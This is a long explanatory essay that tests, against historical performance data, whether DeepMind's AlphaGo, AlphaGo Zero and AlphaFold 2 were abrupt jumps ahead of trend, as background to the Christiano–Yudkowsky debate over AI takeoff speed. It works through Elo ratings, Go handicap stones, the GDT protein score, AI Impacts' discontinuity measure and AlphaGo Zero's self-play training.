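# Were AlphaGo, AlphaZero and AlphaFold 2 Sudden Jumps in AI Progress?

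## What did these systems do, and why does it matter whether they were jumps?

DeepMind, a London laboratory within Google's parent company Alphabet, built the AI systems AlphaGo, AlphaZero and AlphaFold 2 between 2015 and 2020. AlphaGo and AlphaZero play board games, and AlphaFold 2 predicts the shapes of proteins. Each beat the best earlier programs in its field. Researchers who study the risks of very powerful AI have argued ever since about whether these advances were abrupt or roughly what earlier progress would have led people to expect. The answer bears on how much warning people would get before AI far surpasses them.

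### The three systems

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. The rules are short, but there are about 10^170 possible positions. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) attributes the game's difficulty for computers to this enormous number of possibilities and to how hard it is to judge who is ahead in a given position. After decades of work, the best programs still played at an amateur level. AlphaGo combined a tree search, which explores possible continuations of a game, with two neural networks. According to DeepMind's *AlphaGo*, a "policy network" picks out promising moves and a "value network" predicts the winner. DeepMind trained the system on thousands of games between human experts, then had it play against versions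 of itself. In October 2015, AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0. In March 2016, a stronger version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, 4–1 in Seoul.

AlphaZero did not train on human games. It extended the method of AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 Go program that learned only from self-play, to chess and to shogi, a Japanese relative of chess in which captured pieces can return to the board on the other side. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) trained a separate copy for each game, starting from random play with no knowledge beyond the rules. A single network estimates how good each move is and how the game will end, and a tree search uses those estimates to look ahead and choose a move. Training then adjusts the network so that its predicted results move closer to the real ones and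 its move ratings closer to the search's choices. The improved network makes the search better, and the cycle repeats. After four hours, the chess version had overtaken Stockfish, the 2016 computer champion. The fully trained version played 100 games against Stockfish, winning 28 and drawing the rest. The four hours are a little misleading, since 5,000 of Google's specialised AI chips were generating practice games the whole time.

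AlphaFold 2 predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its sequence of amino acids. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Laboratories can measure the shape, with X-rays for instance, but a single protein may take years. Biologists had hoped since the 1970s to compute it from the sequence alone. There are far too many possible shapes to try them all. DeepMind's *AlphaFold* (2020) cites a 1969 estimate of 10^300 for a typical protein. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on about 170,000 known structures, along with large databases of sequences whose structures nobody had measured. Given a new protein, the system looks up the sequences of its evolutionary relatives, which hold clues to which parts of the chain lie close together, and repeatedly refines its prediction of the whole structure. In November 2020 the organisers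 of CASP, the field's regular blind test, announced that AlphaFold 2 had predicted around two thirds of that year's proteins about as accurately as laboratory experiments could measure them.

### The dispute about takeoff

"Takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), expects it to be abrupt. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who previously worked at OpenAI, thinks a more gradual takeoff is more likely.

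*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) states the gradual view as a prediction that events could refute. It predicts that world output will double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, and over eight years before it doubles within two. World output now doubles roughly every 25 years, growing a little under 3% a year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. This "slow" takeoff would therefore still be several times faster than the world economy has ever grown. It counts as slow because the years of 19% growth would come before the year of 100% growth, and everyone could see them.

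The thesis rests on the idea that a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to build than the thing itself, so if many people are trying, somebody will build the worse version sooner. A slightly worse version of a machine that could transform the world would already transform a good deal of it. Christiano is not very confident in the thesis. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander's account of the dispute on his blog Astral Codex Ten, gives Christiano's probability of a fast takeoff as about one in three.

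Yudkowsky accepts that every invention has precursors but denies that they must have comparable effects. When he and Christiano debated this in writing in September 2021, his examples included the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite that physicists assembled in a Chicago squash court in 1942. An hour before it went critical, the pile was almost critical but useless as a source of power. A pile's behaviour depends on its multiplication factor, the average number of new fissions that each fission sets off. At 0.999, the reaction shrinks by a factor of about 22,000 over ten thousand generations, while at 1.001 it grows by about the same factor, even though the two piles are nearly identical in their engineering. Similarly, the Wright brothers' earlier prototypes were not just slightly slower aeroplanes. Yudkowsky expects AI to cross a similar threshold, probably in a research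 prototype, while the economy is still growing at an ordinary rate, and he expects the result to be human extinction.

The two views call for different preparations. If Christiano is right, powerful but not yet overwhelming systems will be in wide use for a period, during which researchers can test safety methods on them and governments can see what is coming. Alexander concludes that the slower the takeoff one expects, the more sense it makes to build the capacity to steer governments and companies. In Yudkowsky's view, there may be no such period, so researchers have to finish the technical work of making AI safe before overwhelming systems arrive, without trial runs on anything similar.

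Nobody has observed a takeoff, so Christiano and Yudkowsky both argue from other cases. Christiano's essay invited believers in sudden breakthroughs to name their best historical examples, and Yudkowsky answered with the evolution of humans from apes, fission weapons, the Wright brothers, AlphaGo and AlphaFold 2. Only the last two are AI systems, the subject of the dispute, and their fields had kept numerical records for years before they appeared. Other people could therefore use such records to check Christiano's reply that Yudkowsky was "significantly overestimating" how far AlphaZero broke with the trend.

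Checking whether these systems were jumps cannot settle the whole dispute. If the records show an enormous break in Go, Christiano can still say that few people had worked on Go programs and that AI as a whole will not be so neglected by the time it matters. If they show smooth progress instead, Yudkowsky loses some of the most relevant examples but can still cite the atomic bomb. The check is still useful because each side based its case partly on these systems, and the size of the break is the part of the argument that can be measured.

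### Scales for games and proteins

Results in chess and Go come on the Elo scale, which turns differences in rating into expected results. If one player is rated d points above another, then

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. Equal players have d = 0 and an expected score of 50%. With a lead of 230 points, 10^(−230/400) is about 0.27, and 1/1.27 comes to about 79%. At 400 points the figure is 91%, and at 800 it is 99%. Only differences carry meaning, so the number 3,000 tells a reader nothing until it is set against another rating from the same list.

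The formula can also be used to estimate ratings from results, unless one side wins every game. A 4–1 score is 80%, which corresponds to a lead of about 240 points, though five games are thin evidence. A 5–0 score corresponds to no finite lead, so rating a program that wins everything requires games against stronger opponents or a head start for its opponents. Silver and colleagues also note that strong chess players draw so often that the scale is compressed in chess compared with Go or shogi. A gain of 100 points in one game is therefore not the same achievement as a gain of 100 points in another.

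Go players also measure differences in skill in stones, a unit older than Elo. The weaker player may put extra stones on the board before the game starts, and the gap is the number of stones that gives both players an equal chance of winning. Among amateurs, one stone is about one rank. DeepMind equated one stone with about 230 Elo points, so a player who is one stone stronger should win roughly four in five games played without extra stones.

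For proteins the main score is the global distance test, or GDT, which runs from 0 to 100. An assessor lays the predicted structure over the measured one and calculates the share of amino acids that fall within a set distance of their true positions. The standard version averages the shares for distances of 1, 2, 4 and 8 angstroms (an angstrom is a tenth of a nanometre). If 55% of a predicted structure's amino acids lie within 1 angstrom, 75% within 2, 90% within 4 and all of them within 8, its score is 80. Unlike Elo, GDT has a maximum, and progress stops being measurable before scores reach it. CASP's *Artificial intelligence solution to a 50-year-old science challenge could ‘revolutionise’ medical research* (2020) explains that above about 90 the remaining differences are no bigger than the expected experimental errors. AlphaFold 2's median score in 2020 was 92.4.

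These scores come from CASP, the Critical Assessment of protein Structure Prediction, which researchers have run every two years since 1994. The organisers collect proteins whose structures laboratories have just worked out, or are still working out, and have not published. They send the amino acid sequences to the competing groups, which have three weeks to return their predictions, and independent scientists then compare these with the measured structures. In 2020, about 100 teams made predictions for about 100 proteins. Teams cannot fit their methods to the answers because nobody outside the laboratories has seen them, so CASP results are more trustworthy than most scores researchers report for their own programs. But the proteins change from round to round, so some of the rise or fall in scores between two rounds reflects how hard the proteins were. The organisers put proteins that resemble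 no known structure in a separate, harder category called "free modelling".

### How to count a jump

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the likely course of AI, collected cases of sudden technological progress in order to judge how likely one is in AI. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) defines a discontinuity as abrupt progress far above what the earlier trend would have led one to expect, and it measures the size in years:

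years ahead of trend = (new record − old record) / (earlier progress per year) − years since the old record.

Suppose the best program at some game is rated 2,000, and the record has been rising by 50 points a year. Two years later, somebody releases a program rated 2,400. The 400-point gain would have taken eight years at the old pace but took only two, so the new program is six years ahead of trend. Subtracting the elapsed time means that catching up to the trend doesn't count. If a century passed without progress and then a century's worth arrived at once, the new program would be zero years ahead.

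AI Impacts counts a jump of more than ten years of progress as a discontinuity, and one of more than a hundred years as a large discontinuity. Those thresholds suit records that go back centuries, like the sizes of ships. But in a field where programs improve noticeably every year, a result that came six years early would surprise the people who work in it.

Nearly all the judgement in this calculation goes into estimating the earlier rate of progress. Had the imaginary record been rising by 20 points a year, the same program would be 18 years ahead. Under AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the researcher decides which stretch of history sets the pace, and whether progress had been linear or exponential. These choices can change the answer completely. The *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship of the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of its time if ships had been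 growing exponentially, but 11 to 13 years ahead on a steeper curve that also fits the record. AI Impacts therefore calls a discontinuity "robust" only if the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to lie well outside any plausible continuation. Ten events in its collection were both robust and more than 100 years ahead of the earlier trend. However, it chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so the share it found is at best an upper limit on how common they are.

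### Performance, technique and effect

People who call AlphaGo a jump may mean that its playing strength rose abruptly, that the ideas behind it were new, or that it suddenly changed something outside the game. One of these can be true without the others. Yudkowsky thinks AlphaGo added very little to existing AI technology "and yet it broke trends on Go performance". The case is useful to him because it suggests that a small step in technique can produce a large step in ability.

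Whether a technology looks like a sudden jump can depend on the measure used. AI Impacts estimated that atomic bombs were about 7,000 years ahead of trend in energy released per weight of explosive, but it found no clear evidence that the first ones were an improvement in energy per dollar.

Elo and GDT measure performance, while Christiano's thesis is about world output, so a jump in either score needs a further argument to count as evidence about the thesis. In 2021 Yudkowsky judged that AlphaFold 2, unlike the first AlphaFold, was good enough to start replacing other ways of finding a protein's structure, but that neither had had much effect outside the laboratory. He argued that designing a vaccine already took only a day and that the remaining delay was bureaucratic. AlphaFold's effect on biology has since grown. *From games to biology and beyond*, by DeepMind's chief executive, Hassabis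 (2026), reports more than three million researchers using the database of AlphaFold's predictions, and the system's leaders shared in the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. That growth took years, although the leap in accuracy had appeared between one CASP round and the next.

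## How far ahead of the trend in computer Go was AlphaGo in 2015 and 2016?

The version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui in October 2015, which DeepMind later called AlphaGo Fan, was about five stones stronger than the best rival programs. Go programs had been gaining about one stone a year, so AlphaGo Fan looks four or five years ahead of the trend. Other reasonable calculations put it anywhere from on trend to ten years ahead, because the record of earlier programs is patchy and there is no agreed way to place professionals and amateurs on one scale.

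### How AlphaGo chose a move

AlphaGo's policy network gave every legal move a probability. DeepMind trained it on about 30 million positions from KGS, a server where people play Go online, until it could predict a strong player's next move 57% of the time. DeepMind then had a copy of the network play against its own earlier versions and adjusted it to favor moves that led to wins. After this training, the copy beat the original network in 80% of games.

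DeepMind trained the value network, which predicts the winner, on one position from each of 30 million games generated with the improved copy. An earlier attempt had used many positions from each human game. Neighbouring positions differ by a single stone and share a result, so that earlier network memorised games and was poor at judging new ones.

During a match, AlphaGo ran thousands of simulations before each move and built up a tree of possible continuations. Each simulation started from the current position and worked its way down the tree, at every point taking the move with the highest value of

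Q + c × P / (1 + N).

Here Q is the average result of earlier simulations that tried the move, P is the policy network's probability for it, and N is the number of those simulations. The factor c sets how much the search explores, and it grows slowly as simulations add up. Suppose one move has a probability of 0.4 and has been tried 99 times, and another has a probability of 0.05 and has been tried 4 times. The second terms are 0.004c and 0.01c, so the search will try the less-tried move again unless its results so far are clearly worse.

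When a simulation reached a position at the edge of the tree, the value network evaluated it, and a much cruder policy, about 1,500 times faster than the main one, played the game out to see who won. AlphaGo averaged the two results and used the average to update Q for every move on the path. When its time ran out, it played the move with the most visits. The search used the original policy network, which imitated people, even though the self-trained copy was the stronger player. Silver and colleagues suggest in their 2016 paper that people consider a wider variety of promising moves, which gives the search more options to explore.

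### Programs that already had parts of the method

Before 2006, the main difficulty was judging a position, and programs relied on hand-written rules. Nick Wedd, who collected the results of games between people and programs, notes in computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* that extra processor power had little effect from about 2000 to 2006. Monte Carlo tree search then let programs judge a position by playing many semi-random games from it and counting the wins, so more computing power allowed more games and a better estimate.

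The move-predicting network also came before AlphaGo. A University of Alberta timeline lists two built independently around the end of 2014, one by Christopher Clark and Amos Storkey at the University of Edinburgh and the other by Chris Maddison, Aja Huang, Ilya Sutskever and David Silver. Huang and Silver went on to lead the work on AlphaGo. At Facebook, Yuandong Tian and Yan Zhu combined such a network with tree search in a program called DarkForest. By January 2016 its best version had a solid 5-dan rating on KGS, two or three ranks higher than a few months earlier. (Amateur ranks run from about 30 kyu for a beginner up to 1 kyu, and then from 1 dan upwards.) An experimental version of Zen, one of the two leading commercial programs, reportedly used neural networks too, and it briefly reached the 7-dan range that month.

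AlphaGo and DarkForest, which came out at almost the same time, both combined deep learning with search, although an AI researcher quoted in Future of Life Institute's *Are Humans Dethroned in Go?* (2016) called AlphaGo "the first clear hybrid of deep learning with an algorithmic search method". AlphaGo's new component was the value network. When DeepMind switched it off and left the rest of the system in place, AlphaGo's rating fell by 474 Elo points, or about two stones. The remaining system used the same general method as DarkForest and was still about two stones better than any commercial program. So perhaps half of the lead came from the value network, and the rest from using a known method better and with more computing power.

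### The trend before 2015

Most later arguments about the trend go back to *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013), a report for MIRI. It found that Go programs had improved by about one stone a year for three decades, and that faster hardware could account for around half of the gain. Doubling a program's computing power added roughly 100 Elo points, though less at higher levels of play. With a 100-point gain, a program beats the same program running on half the computing power about 65% of the time.

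Progress was uneven around the average of one stone a year. In the Ing Cup, a competition that ran until 2000, the winning program played strong young trainees for prizes and received handicap stones. The handicap a program needed fell from seventeen stones to thirteen in one year, but didn't fall at all during another three-year period. Some of this unevenness arose because the contest measured progress only in steps of two stones. For the 1980s and 1990s, Grace also used estimates by David Fotland, who wrote a leading program. He warned that the early data were poor because programs seldom entered human tournaments and so had no ratings. The data are better from the time programs started playing on KGS, where Zen rose by close to one dan a year between 2009 and 2013.

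Wikipedia's *Computer Go* says Zen reached 5 dan on KGS in 2011, running on a 26-core machine at 15 seconds a move. In 2012 it beat Masaki Takemiya, a professional of the top rank, 9 dan, first with a handicap of five stones and then with four. Crazy Stone, the other leading commercial program, beat the 9-dan professional Yoshio Ishida with a four-stone handicap in 2013. In 2014 it played a match without handicap against Franz-Jozef Dickhut, a 6-dan amateur. It won the first game by a point and a half but lost the match.

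### DeepMind's ratings

For the 2016 paper, Silver and colleagues ran a tournament between AlphaGo and other programs, allowing about five seconds a move. They set the rating scale using Fan Hui's existing rating of 2,908.

| Player | Elo rating | Stones above or below Crazy Stone (230 points each) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GNU Go | 431 | −6.5 |
| Fuego | 1,148 | −3.4 |
| Pachi | 1,298 | −2.7 |
| Zen | 1,888 | −0.2 |
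| Crazy Stone | 1,929 | 0 |
| AlphaGo, single machine | 2,890 | +4.2 |
| Fan Hui | 2,908 | +4.3 |
| AlphaGo, distributed | 3,140 | +5.3 |

The single-machine version of AlphaGo had 48 ordinary processors and 8 graphics chips, which run neural networks quickly. The distributed version, which played Fan Hui, spread its search over 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips.

Running on one machine, AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other programs. The handicap games are a better basis for a rating because their results were less lopsided. Crazy Stone lost 77% of its games to AlphaGo even with four free stones, so AlphaGo was stronger by the value of the handicap plus about 210 rating points. Wedd counts a four-stone handicap as three and a half stones, because the player giving it moves first. The total gap was therefore about 4.4 stones, close to the 4.2 in the table.

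The lead depended heavily on hardware. With one graphics chip instead of eight, AlphaGo's Elo rating fell to 2,181, about one stone above Crazy Stone. A second chip raised it to 2,738, but later doublings added much less. Going from 8 chips to 176, about four and a half doublings, added 250 points, or about 56 per doubling. Sarah Constantin (2017), in *Performance Trends in AI*, took this as a sign that exponential growth in hardware produces only linear growth in Elo, or less.

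Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who analysed the result within weeks of its announcement, thought these figures should make people somewhat less impressed by AlphaGo's suddenness. No earlier Go program on record had used comparable computing power. He wanted to keep separate records for small and large machines, so that a program running on a big cluster would not count as a break from a trend set by hobbyists on desktop computers. He thought AlphaGo was probably better than its rivals on equal hardware, but nobody had run that comparison. He guessed that its reported performance was a few years ahead of the trend, but it wasn't obvious to him whether it was still ahead after adjusting for effort, data and hardware.

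### Was AlphaGo Fan early?

Christiano argued that AlphaGo was hardly ahead of the trend at all. In a September 2021 debate with Yudkowsky and Ajeya Cotra, another researcher who forecasts AI progress, he started from Grace's trend of one stone a year and a level of 4 to 5 amateur dan in 2012. By DeepMind's ratings, AlphaGo Fan was 4 to 5 stones stronger than that about four years later. The old trend would account for four of those stones. Christiano attributed one stone to the extra computing AlphaGo used while playing, which matches the 250-point rating difference between the single-machine and distributed versions. Together, these account for the whole gain without a jump. He also argued that beating the best human players was not a big discontinuity, because they were only another stone or two stronger.

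He added that this understated the achievement because AlphaGo was a prototype that was still improving fast. He gave a much larger figure for its successor, AlphaGo Zero, eventually about ten years.

The weak point in the calculation is that Christiano treated the rival programs in DeepMind's chart as if they played at the 2012 level. But Andy Okun, reporting from a Go summit in Wuzhen in 2017, wrote that Silver described the previous best programs as about 6 dan. If so, programs had gained only a stone or two in the three years before AlphaGo, and AlphaGo Fan was six or seven stones above the 2012 level. That puts it about three years ahead of a trend of one stone a year.

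AI Impacts' formula gives a larger number because it counts from the last record before the jump. AlphaGo Fan was 5.3 stones above programs that were less than a year old, so it was between four and five years ahead. If progress really slowed to half a stone a year after 2012, as those figures imply, 5.3 stones is more than ten years of progress. Brundage also saw a slowdown in the years before AlphaGo, followed by a burst in the last few months, when the other teams began using neural networks. I would not put much weight on the ten-year figure, since it is based on three slow years and leaves out the three decades before them.

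Yudkowsky objected to measuring progress in stones. He pointed out that nobody would chart progress in chess by how many pawns a program could give away, and said that someone looking back might have picked stones because they made the graph look smooth. He called the climb from 5-dan amateur to top professional in four years "a HELL of a leap". Christiano replied that by "stone" he only meant a fixed number of Elo points, and that his graph dated from before AlphaGo, which rules out the objection that the unit was chosen in hindsight.

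Yudkowsky also asked whether professional ranks are compressed in Elo or only in handicap stones, and the answer affects how far ahead of the trend AlphaGo appears. Computer-go.info puts everyone on one scale by treating a professional rank as a third of a stone and the lowest professionals as 6⅓ amateur dan. This makes Fan Hui, a 2-dan professional, 6⅔ dan, less than a stone above the 6-dan programs. DeepMind's ratings put him more than four stones above them. AlphaGo Fan won eight of its ten games against him, including three of five informal games at a faster pace, so it was about one stone stronger than he was. That puts it above 11 dan on DeepMind's scale but a little under 8 dan on computer-go.info's, which is the level programs would have reached by late 2015 if they had gained one stone a year from 2012.

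Part of the difference may be that a stone is worth more Elo points among stronger players, who convert the same advantage into a win more reliably. One stone between professionals is probably worth more than 230 points. Wedd warns that national and online rating systems differ considerably and that he had to treat nearly all of them alike.

Yudkowsky also doubted the starting point, suspecting that the 5-dan ratings came from fairly narrow conditions, such as timed games. He was right about Zen, whose rating came from games at 15 seconds a move, which is fast enough to make people blunder but not programs. But the handicap games give about the same rating. A program that beats a 9-dan professional with a four-stone handicap is about 5½ dan on Wedd's scale, and Dickhut's win puts Crazy Stone a little below 6 dan in 2014. Each of these results is weak evidence because it comes from a single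 game or a short match, but they agree well enough that the starting level is unlikely to be wrong by more than a stone.

AI Impacts never settled whether AlphaGo was a discontinuity. Its collection of discontinuities includes chess and image recognition but not Go, and its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* says AI Impacts had not investigated the claim that AlphaZero was one. Nearly every estimate in this section would put AlphaGo Fan below AI Impacts' threshold for a discontinuity, which is ten years ahead of the trend.

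### The version that beat Lee Sedol

AlphaGo's second jump was in some ways more striking than the first. According to Okun, Silver told the summit that AlphaGo Fan could give the previous best programs four stones, and that AlphaGo Lee could give AlphaGo Fan three. The matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol were five months apart, and at the old rate, programs would have improved by less than half a stone in that time.

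Adding Silver's figures makes AlphaGo Lee seven stones stronger than the programs of 2015, or more than six years ahead of trend. Games against people suggest a smaller lead. Around 2012 and 2013, the best programs needed about four stones to beat 9-dan professionals, and according to University of Alberta material, professionals still won when they gave three. Lee Sedol was stronger than Takemiya and Ishida, who were by then in their sixties, so he might have given five. AlphaGo Lee's 4–1 win over Lee suggests it was about one stone stronger than he was. The total gain is then five or six stones in about three years, which is two to three years ahead of trend.

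I think the lower figure deserves more weight than it usually gets. Each new AlphaGo had learned in part from games against its own earlier versions, and programs built alike tend to share weaknesses, so a new version can beat an old one by a wide margin without being that much better against other opponents. Christiano made the same point about DeepMind's ratings, which he thought overstated differences at the top. But the lower figure is uncertain too, because five games are little evidence of how far ahead the winner is, and nobody tested whether AlphaGo could have beaten Lee while giving him handicap stones.

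*Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* (Yudkowsky 2016), written after AlphaGo's second win and posted during the third game, argued that games which looked even to professionals might have been steadily slipping away from Lee. AlphaGo is designed to maximise its chance of winning, whatever the margin, so it will give up points for safety. Early in the match, while the first game still seemed in doubt, Yudkowsky had tweeted that he would be most surprised if the winner took only three of the five games. He reasoned that DeepMind had fixed the date in advance and would have needed luck for AlphaGo to be at exactly Lee's level by then. He wrote that programs were about as good as the best players for "a week in late January."

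Then Lee won the fourth game, in which AlphaGo played some plainly bad moves. Yudkowsky added a note saying that this partly invalidated his argument and that people might be able to beat a mostly superhuman program for longer than he had thought. He now described AlphaGo as "superhuman with bugs".

Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, finds that programs were already better than human beginners by 1987 but didn't clearly pass the best players until 2017, so they took more than thirty years to cross the whole human range. Yudkowsky's week refers only to the very top of that range. Programs overtook one class of amateur after another for decades, and then AlphaGo went from beating a European champion to beating one of the best players in the world over a single winter.

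The other programs give a rough idea of where computer Go would have been without DeepMind. In June and July 2016, Zen beat two 6-dan professionals with a two-stone handicap in its favor, according to computer-go.info. Crazy Stone lost an even game to Hajin Lee, a 3-dan professional, on 5 June. On Wedd's scale, Zen's wins suggest a level of at least 6½ dan, perhaps half a stone stronger than the year before. Although these teams could read DeepMind's published method and some had their own neural networks, their programs were still improving at roughly the old pace and were several stones behind AlphaGo.

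### What forecasters expected

In the abstract of their 2016 paper, Silver and colleagues describe beating a professional as "a feat previously thought to be at least a decade away". When the result came out, Yudkowsky cited this as a break of at least a decade from the trend in computer Go. But the quotation describes people's expectations rather than the trend itself, and people who knew the trend had used it to make quite different forecasts.

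Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, wrote in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that programs were improving by about one dan a year and might beat the world champion "in about a decade" if that continued. Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, also expected this to take about ten years. But Hiroshi Yamashita, another Go programmer, extended the trend in 2011 and predicted superhuman play in four years, which was only a year too early. Michael Bowling, whose group had essentially solved a form of two-player poker, told Brundage in early 2015 that it would take five years at most.

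Much of the gap can come from where professionals are placed on the amateur scale. If the world champion is at 9 dan, as in Wedd's conversion, a program at 5 or 6 dan in 2014 needs three or four more years to reach that level. If all professionals rank above the strongest amateurs, and each of the nine professional ranks is worth a large fraction of a stone, the same program needs about ten. So we can't use Bostrom's estimate of a decade to measure how early AlphaGo was, even though he was extrapolating the same rate as Christiano.

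DeepMind's announcement of the Fan Hui result in January 2016 came as a large surprise to users of public forecasting sites. On Metaculus, where anyone can submit probabilities, the forecast on a question about computer Go in 2016 rose from around 20% to around 90%. The question covered only that year, so a forecaster who expected a computer win in 2017 could reasonably have given it a low probability. DeepMind had also kept the October match secret for three months, so some of the surprise was at news its staff already knew.

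Forecasters were much less wrong about the Lee Sedol match than Yudkowsky remembered. In 2021 he recalled that "superforecasters", people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, had given AlphaGo a 20% chance, and that he had bet alongside them and lost. A reader found that Good Judgment Open, a public site run by the company that employs many superforecasters, had AlphaGo at 65% the day before the first game, and that this forecast had been fairly stable since early February. Metaculus had it at 64%. Yudkowsky replied that both sites are open to everyone and that he had meant only the superforecasters. He linked to one who he thought had given a figure close to 20%, but nobody produced a group forecast that low. Other readers thought the correction made little difference, because the forecasts had still jumped, only after the Fan Hui result rather than after the Lee Sedol match.

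The 65% forecast that AlphaGo would beat Lee was much higher than the old trend implied. AlphaGo Fan was about one stone stronger than Fan Hui, and Lee was 2⅓ stones stronger than Fan Hui on Wedd's scale. If AlphaGo had kept to the old trend of one stone a year, five months later it would still have been almost a stone weaker than Lee, with roughly a 22% chance of winning each game and less than a 10% chance of winning three out of five. Forecasters who said 65% must have expected DeepMind to improve the program much faster than that, or thought it had been stronger in October than the games showed. They therefore had little reason to be surprised when it won, even though by DeepMind's account it had gained three stones over the winter.

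## How much further did AlphaGo Zero go?

By DeepMind's ratings, AlphaGo Zero was about 14 stones stronger in October 2017 than the best commercial Go programs had been two years earlier. At the old pace of one stone a year, programs would have reached that level in about 2030. Christiano, who thought AlphaGo Fan was barely ahead of the trend, estimated that AlphaGo Zero was about ten years ahead of it. The true figure could easily be three years lower or two years higher, because much of the gain was measured in games between versions of AlphaGo.

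### The training loop

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) replaced AlphaGo's policy and value networks with a single network that does both jobs. Its input is the current position, the seven positions before it and whose turn it is. The earlier positions matter because Go forbids repeating a position, so the stones on the board don't always show which moves are legal. One output, p, is a list of 362 probabilities, one for each point on the board and one for passing. The other output, v, predicts the result for the player about to move, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win.

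The network starts with random settings, so the first games are nonsense. Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations, which takes about 0.4 seconds. Each simulation follows moves down the tree by nearly the same rule as AlphaGo's, but when it reaches a new position, it uses only the network's v to evaluate it. The program then calculates the share of simulations that went through each move, called π. If 1,120 of the 1,600 went through one move, its π is 0.7. Because the search examines what follows each move and runs fewer simulations through moves that turn out badly, π is usually a better guide than the network's own p.

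For the first 30 moves of a game, the program picks moves at random in proportion to π, which keeps the games varied. After that, it plays the move its search visited most. It also mixes random noise into the network's probabilities at the start of each search, so that it sometimes examines moves to which the network gave a low probability.

When the game ends, the rules determine who won. For every position in the game, the program stores π and the result z, which is 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost. DeepMind trained the network on random batches of positions from the latest 500,000 games, adjusting it to reduce

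loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖².

The first term is the squared error in the predicted result. The second is a sum over all moves a, and it is smallest when the network's probabilities equal the search's shares. In the third, θ is the set of all adjustable numbers in the network, and ‖θ‖² is the sum of their squares. This sum is multiplied by a small constant c, here 0.0001. The third term penalises large values, which makes the network less likely to memorise particular games.

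Suppose the network gives three candidate moves probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the search ends up giving them 20%, 70% and 10% of its visits. The second term is then 1.14. It would have been 0.80, the lowest possible value, if the network's probabilities had matched the search's percentages. Suppose also that v was 0.4, which corresponds to a 70% chance of winning, and the player lost. The first term is (−1 − 0.4)², or 1.96, whereas a win would have made it 0.36. Training raises the probability the network gives the second candidate and lowers its estimate of the chance of winning from positions like this one.

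The better network then guides the next searches, which produce better targets. After every 1,000 training steps, the newest network played 400 games against the best one so far. It replaced that network for generating training games only if it won more than 55% of the 400.

Earlier programs had already learned from self-play. Silver and colleagues list some that reached a high level in backgammon, chess and other games, and two Go programs, NeuroGo and RLGO, that reached only weak amateur level. AlphaGo Lee also learned partly from self-play. DeepMind trained its value network on fast games between copies of the whole program, and repeated this several times. AlphaGo Zero's new step was to train the network that guides the search on the moves the search chose.

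Each game yields only one result, so the network learns fairly little from who won. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019), which introduced the open-source program KataGo, treats this as a major limit on learning. KataGo's network also predicts who will own each point at the end of the game. If it loses because it misjudged one corner, it can learn which corner that was instead of having to infer it from the loss alone.

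### What DeepMind took out

DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero without human games. It also removed the hand-built features that earlier versions received along with the positions of the stones, such as how many stones a move would capture and whether it would work as a ladder, a chain of forced captures that can run across the board. AlphaGo Zero used one network instead of two, and no fast playouts to the end of the game. It still had the rules and the scoring system, a network shaped to fit the board's grid, and the knowledge that rotating or reflecting a position changes nothing. It could fill in its own eyes, the empty points that keep a group of stones alive, although all previous programs had ruled out such moves.

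DeepMind's own experiments suggest that part of AlphaGo Zero's gain came from better network design, not from learning without human games. Silver and colleagues trained four networks on the same set of self-play games to compare designs. Replacing AlphaGo Lee's older design with a residual network, a design from image recognition in which each block of layers adds a correction to its input, added over 600 Elo points. Merging the two networks into one added roughly another 600. AlphaGo Zero's final lead over AlphaGo Lee was 1,446 points, so these changes could account for most of it, although gains measured separately do not necessarily sum to the combined gain.

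AlphaGo Master, the version that beat top professionals 60–0 online in January 2017, supports the same conclusion. It used AlphaGo Zero's training method and network design but started from human games and kept the hand-built features and the playouts. Its rating was only 327 points below AlphaGo Zero's. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) attributes the system's much greater strength to the change of algorithm. That fits these results if "algorithm" means the training loop and not just the absence of human games.

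Human games turned out to be a poor guide to the strongest play. DeepMind trained a copy of the network to imitate people, and it predicted 54% of professionals' moves correctly, compared with 49% for the self-taught network. But the self-taught network became the stronger player within 24 hours of starting to train.

### Results

DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero twice. The first run lasted three days and produced 4.9 million games. After three hours, the program focused on capturing stones, as a beginner would, and by 19 hours it had learned the basics of keeping groups alive. It passed AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours. Its rating rose smoothly throughout the run. It learned ladders surprisingly late, though they are one of the first things people learn. After 72 hours it played AlphaGo Lee under the conditions of the Seoul match, with two hours of thinking time for each side, and won 100–0. AlphaGo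 Zero used 4 of Google's AI chips, compared with 48 for AlphaGo Lee.

The second run used a network with twice as many blocks and lasted 40 days, during which the program played 29 million games against itself. This version beat AlphaGo Master 89–11. Silver and colleagues then rated the programs in games with five seconds per move, keeping Crazy Stone and AlphaGo Fan fixed at their older ratings.

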